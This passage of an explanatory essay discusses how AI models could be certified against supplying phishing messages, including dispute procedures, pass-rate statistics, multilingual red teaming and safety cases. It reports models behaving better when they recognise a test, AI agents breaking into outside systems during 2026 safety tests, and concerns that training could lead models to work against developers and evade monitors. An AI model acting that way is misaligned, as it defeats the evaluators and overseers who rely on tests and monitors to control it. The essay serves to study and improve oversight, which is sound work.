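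Complaints that 1% is too strict or too lenient go to the committee that wrote the standard. The adjudicators can only decide what the existing text requires.

### The developer says an answer was harmless

Suppose the system produces five usable messages in 773 requests and fails. The developer disputes two of them.

In one, the user asked for a fake bank message, and the model wrote a short lesson on how to recognise one. The lesson includes four lines of an example, which stop before the request for a password. In the other, the model wrote a complete message under the heading "For training only".

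The laboratory mixes both answers with 20 others, so the adjudicators first grade them without knowing which ones the developer has disputed. Then they read the developer's argument and the laboratory's reply. The developer may respond once, which the Ada panel didn't normally allow makers to do.

The adjudicators change the grade for the four-line example, which isn't usable because a criminal would have to write the request for the password. They keep the grade for the other answer because anyone can delete its heading. The count falls from five to four, and the system still fails. It would have passed if the adjudicators had accepted both arguments, so the outcome depended on how they read one definition. They publish their reasons for that reading without the full text of the withheld requests.

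The answers are mixed because developers will dispute only the failures. Suppose a developer disputes every failure, and the adjudicators wrongly overturn one genuine failure in five. A system that fails 1% of the time would then pass the test about 13% of the time, compared with at most 5% under the original rule. Adjudicators grading unlabelled answers will find it harder to favour the developer, and they may also find wrongful passes, which count against the system.

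The ruling on the four-line example changes how graders should read "usable". The laboratory keeps all the answers, so the owner can look for similar ones from other models, and a developer that failed because of the same mistake gets its certificate without having to ask. The ruling on the heading could instead put a certified model over the limit, if graders had let such headings through before. That model's developer relied on the earlier grading in good faith, so it gets 30 days to fix and retest the system before the certificate lapses.

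### A researcher says the suite is too lenient

The developer fixes the system, which then passes with two failures. A researcher in Nairobi files a petition on two grounds.

She points out that the developer advertises Swahili support, but the suite's twelve languages don't include it. Using an ordinary account, she sent 200 requests in Swahili and got 14 usable messages, a failure rate of 7%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting at least 14 would be less than one in a million. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* already lists multilingual and multicultural work among its methods of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

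Her figure alone isn't grounds for cancelling the certificate, since she may have picked requests that she expected to work, but it easily justifies a proper test. A six-month public review like the Ada standard's would take too long if criminals are already using the gap, so the owner adds "Swahili not tested" to the certificate after the first look. The laboratory then finds writers and graders and runs a Swahili test within 60 days. If the system fails, the developer can repair it, stop offering Swahili or give up the certificate. Other developers get three months' notice before Swahili becomes part of their tests.

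Her second ground is that the graders wrongly passed an answer in the published sample. The model declines in the first sentence but supplies the whole message further down, and the graders had apparently stopped reading too early. The laboratory rereads all the stored answers and finds three such cases in total, which raises the count of failures from two to five. It suspends the certificate and rechecks every other model those graders worked on.

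Adding Swahili to the pool wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose 39 of the 773 requests are in Swahili, and the system fails 10% of those and none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so it meets the rule as written, even though Swahili speakers get much less protection. The fault is in the standard, so the committee has to fix it. It could add a looser limit of 5% for each language, tested with 124 requests per language and at most two failures allowed. Thirteen languages would take 1,612 requests, and a system that fails 0.2% of the time in every language would have about a 97% chance of passing all thirteen.

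The researcher risked losing her account or facing a lawsuit by filing this petition, because a developer's terms of use may forbid requests for phishing messages. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research if auditors follow established good practice. A reward for successful petitions, like Epoch's for errors in FrontierMath, would also help.

### No agreed standard exists

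Critics could object that the example depends on a text nobody has written. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a chain from laws through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certificates, and identifies standardised procedures as one of the missing parts. For example, a law may require a developer to assess fairness without specifying how.

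The best reply is to test narrow properties first. People who disagree about what a safe AI system is may still agree on what a phishing message is. The 1% limit is a policy choice, like a speed limit, that a committee can make without settling any deep question about AI.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A Chinese news report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, describes plans for it to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents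 and certify auditors' qualifications.

A document from SAFA might lack the consensus that ISO/IEC require of a standard. Meta's chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that some people also fear SAFA will create a barrier to developers of open models. These objections deserve weight because three large companies could easily write a test that suits their own products.

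OpenAI's proposals are far from a usable test. It has argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base those levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Nobody could sensibly petition against such a figure, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code, and its chief scientist accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare.

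### Some tests are too dangerous to publish

The owner of a phishing test suite could publish all of it after use without doing much harm. Publishing all of a test suite of requests for help with biological weapons would be dangerous, because the correct grade for an answer may reveal which instructions would work.

The petition procedure can still work here as a confidential review like the one described earlier, if the adjudicators and the developer's specialist all have security clearance. The standard and the grading questions stay public, but only in general terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for audits, such as letting only some members of the audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

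The outsider's petition is weakened most, because a researcher would have to obtain dangerous material to prove that a model supplies it, and few should try. The owner can partly make up for this by paying a second cleared team to grade a random sample of answers from scratch and publishing how often the two teams disagree. That would reveal careless grading, but not a mistaken belief that both teams share. Users should therefore trust a certificate based on secret tests less than one based on tests anyone can dispute.

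### Models change too often

A developer may update its system every few weeks, and a laboratory needs at least a week to test one version. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reviewing its model reports at least every six months, and it must revise them if further training changes what the model can do, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A certificate for an exact version would need to be reviewed much more often.

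Retesting after a change could follow the model of Ada's derived certificates. When the developer changes the weights, instructions or filters, it runs the test itself on newly drawn requests, and the laboratory regrades a random sample of the answers. Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, need no test. The developer can release an urgent repair immediately but must submit the test results within ten days.

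If the test were repeated every month, most good developers would fail at least once a year through bad luck. A good system that fails on 0.2% of requests has a 93% chance of passing each test, but only about a 41% chance of passing all twelve. If the laboratory instead sends 1,315 requests per test and allows seven failures, the chance of passing all twelve rises to about 93% and the protection against a bad system stays the same, but the laboratory has 70% more grading to do.

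### Models that behave better under test

Evaluation awareness could distort this test too, since a model that recognises it is being tested might refuse phishing requests it would otherwise fulfil. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which the problem blocks further progress.

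For common requests like these, the laboratory can also check real use. After release, it could draw 500 phishing requests at random from the developer's anonymised logs. Criminals are unlikely to consent to this, so the terms of use would have to permit it. If the system failed twice in 773 test requests but 15 times in 500 real ones, whether it keeps its certificate should depend on the real-use result. The sample would still miss phishing requests that the developer's search of the logs failed to recognise.

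Use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures, as a test suite's owner should. But this worked because OpenAI was watching a small group of its own staff. Waiting for an example from real use is unacceptable when the failure is rare and catastrophic, and a fixed test can't make up for the missing example.

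### Laboratories may lack the skill or the security

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during safety tests at leading AI companies. A small independent laboratory might well do worse at containing them. After one such incident, OpenAI imposed stricter security on its training and testing environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this took substantial engineering work and caused costly delays. OpenAI says many tests of its newest model had to wait until their environments met the new requirements.

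The danger depends on the test. A laboratory that asks for phishing messages, with the model's tools switched off, needs good graders and ordinary computers. One that lets an agent try to hack into a network needs an isolated facility and people who can stop the run. An accreditation body should therefore approve laboratories separately for each level of hazard. For the most dangerous tests, the laboratory's staff could supervise a run inside the developer's own secure facility, much as Ada laboratories watched tests at the maker's office. If nobody can run a test safely, the laboratory should refuse to run it, and the developer shouldn't get the certificate.

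Competence is easier to check. An accreditation body could send each laboratory a system deliberately altered to supply phishing messages in 3% of cases. A competent laboratory would almost certainly fail the system, which should produce about 23 failures when the rule allows three. Another altered system could refuse too many legitimate requests.

Finding enough competent laboratories is harder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt it has enough expertise and money. Some of those insiders are planning a rival body, so they have an interest in how the centre is judged. They may still be right, and the simplest remedy would be to give the centre more money.

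### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a safety case can address questions that no set of test items could settle.

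The phishing example shows why a developer might need a safety case as well as a conformity test. A criminal can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one usable message. The developer could argue that it blocks an account after five refusals, which cuts the chance to about 5% per account. It would then need evidence that the blocking works and that opening new accounts is difficult, because a criminal with twenty accounts gets a hundred attempts again. The conformity test measures the 1% rate, but the developer has to explain in the safety case whether that rate is low enough.

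On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

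The review procedure is the part that most resembles a petition. According to another Chinese report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team looks for weaknesses in the argument, writes a dissent, and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

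These are good rules, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express notes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi thought the guidelines would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that listing risks one by one can miss a risk nobody thought to list.

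The dissent also depends on employees feeling free to write it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. They argued that the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. This is their own account, and they have an obvious grievance. Still, a company can't show outsiders that the process is fair when it employs both the dissenter and the leaders who rule on the dissent.

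Outside assessors could help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. Their first assessments are to complement OpenAI's safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

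Apollo's task includes checking that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. A laboratory couldn't look up an expected result for either claim.

| Question | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system supply phishing messages in over 1% of the described cases? | Fixed test | The laboratory can repeat it and grade by a shared definition |
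| Does the filter also work in Swahili? | Fixed test | The same, with graders who read Swahili |
| Is a 1% failure rate low enough? | Safety case | It depends on retries, other safeguards and how much harm people will accept |
| Can a determined attacker get round the safeguards? | Safety case, with evidence from red teaming | Attackers invent methods that aren't in the sample |
| Did training encourage the model to deceive its developer? | Safety case | There is one training history, and the evidence needs interpretation |
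| Would monitors catch a real attempt at sabotage? | Both | A laboratory can plant attempts, but someone must argue that real ones would look similar |

A developer could easily misuse either method. It might present a pass on the phishing test as proof that its model is safe, or write a long argument to avoid a simple test that its model would fail. A regulator should insist on a test wherever one is possible, and make the developer use the result in its safety case even if it is bad.

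Outsiders could challenge a safety case too, if the developer numbered its claims and stated what evidence would refute each one. In the phishing example, one claim would be that a criminal can't easily open new accounts. A researcher who opened twenty in an afternoon could file a petition against that claim alone. The adjudicators would only have to decide whether the claim was false, not whether the whole system was safe. If the claim was false, the developer would have to repair the argument or withdraw it.
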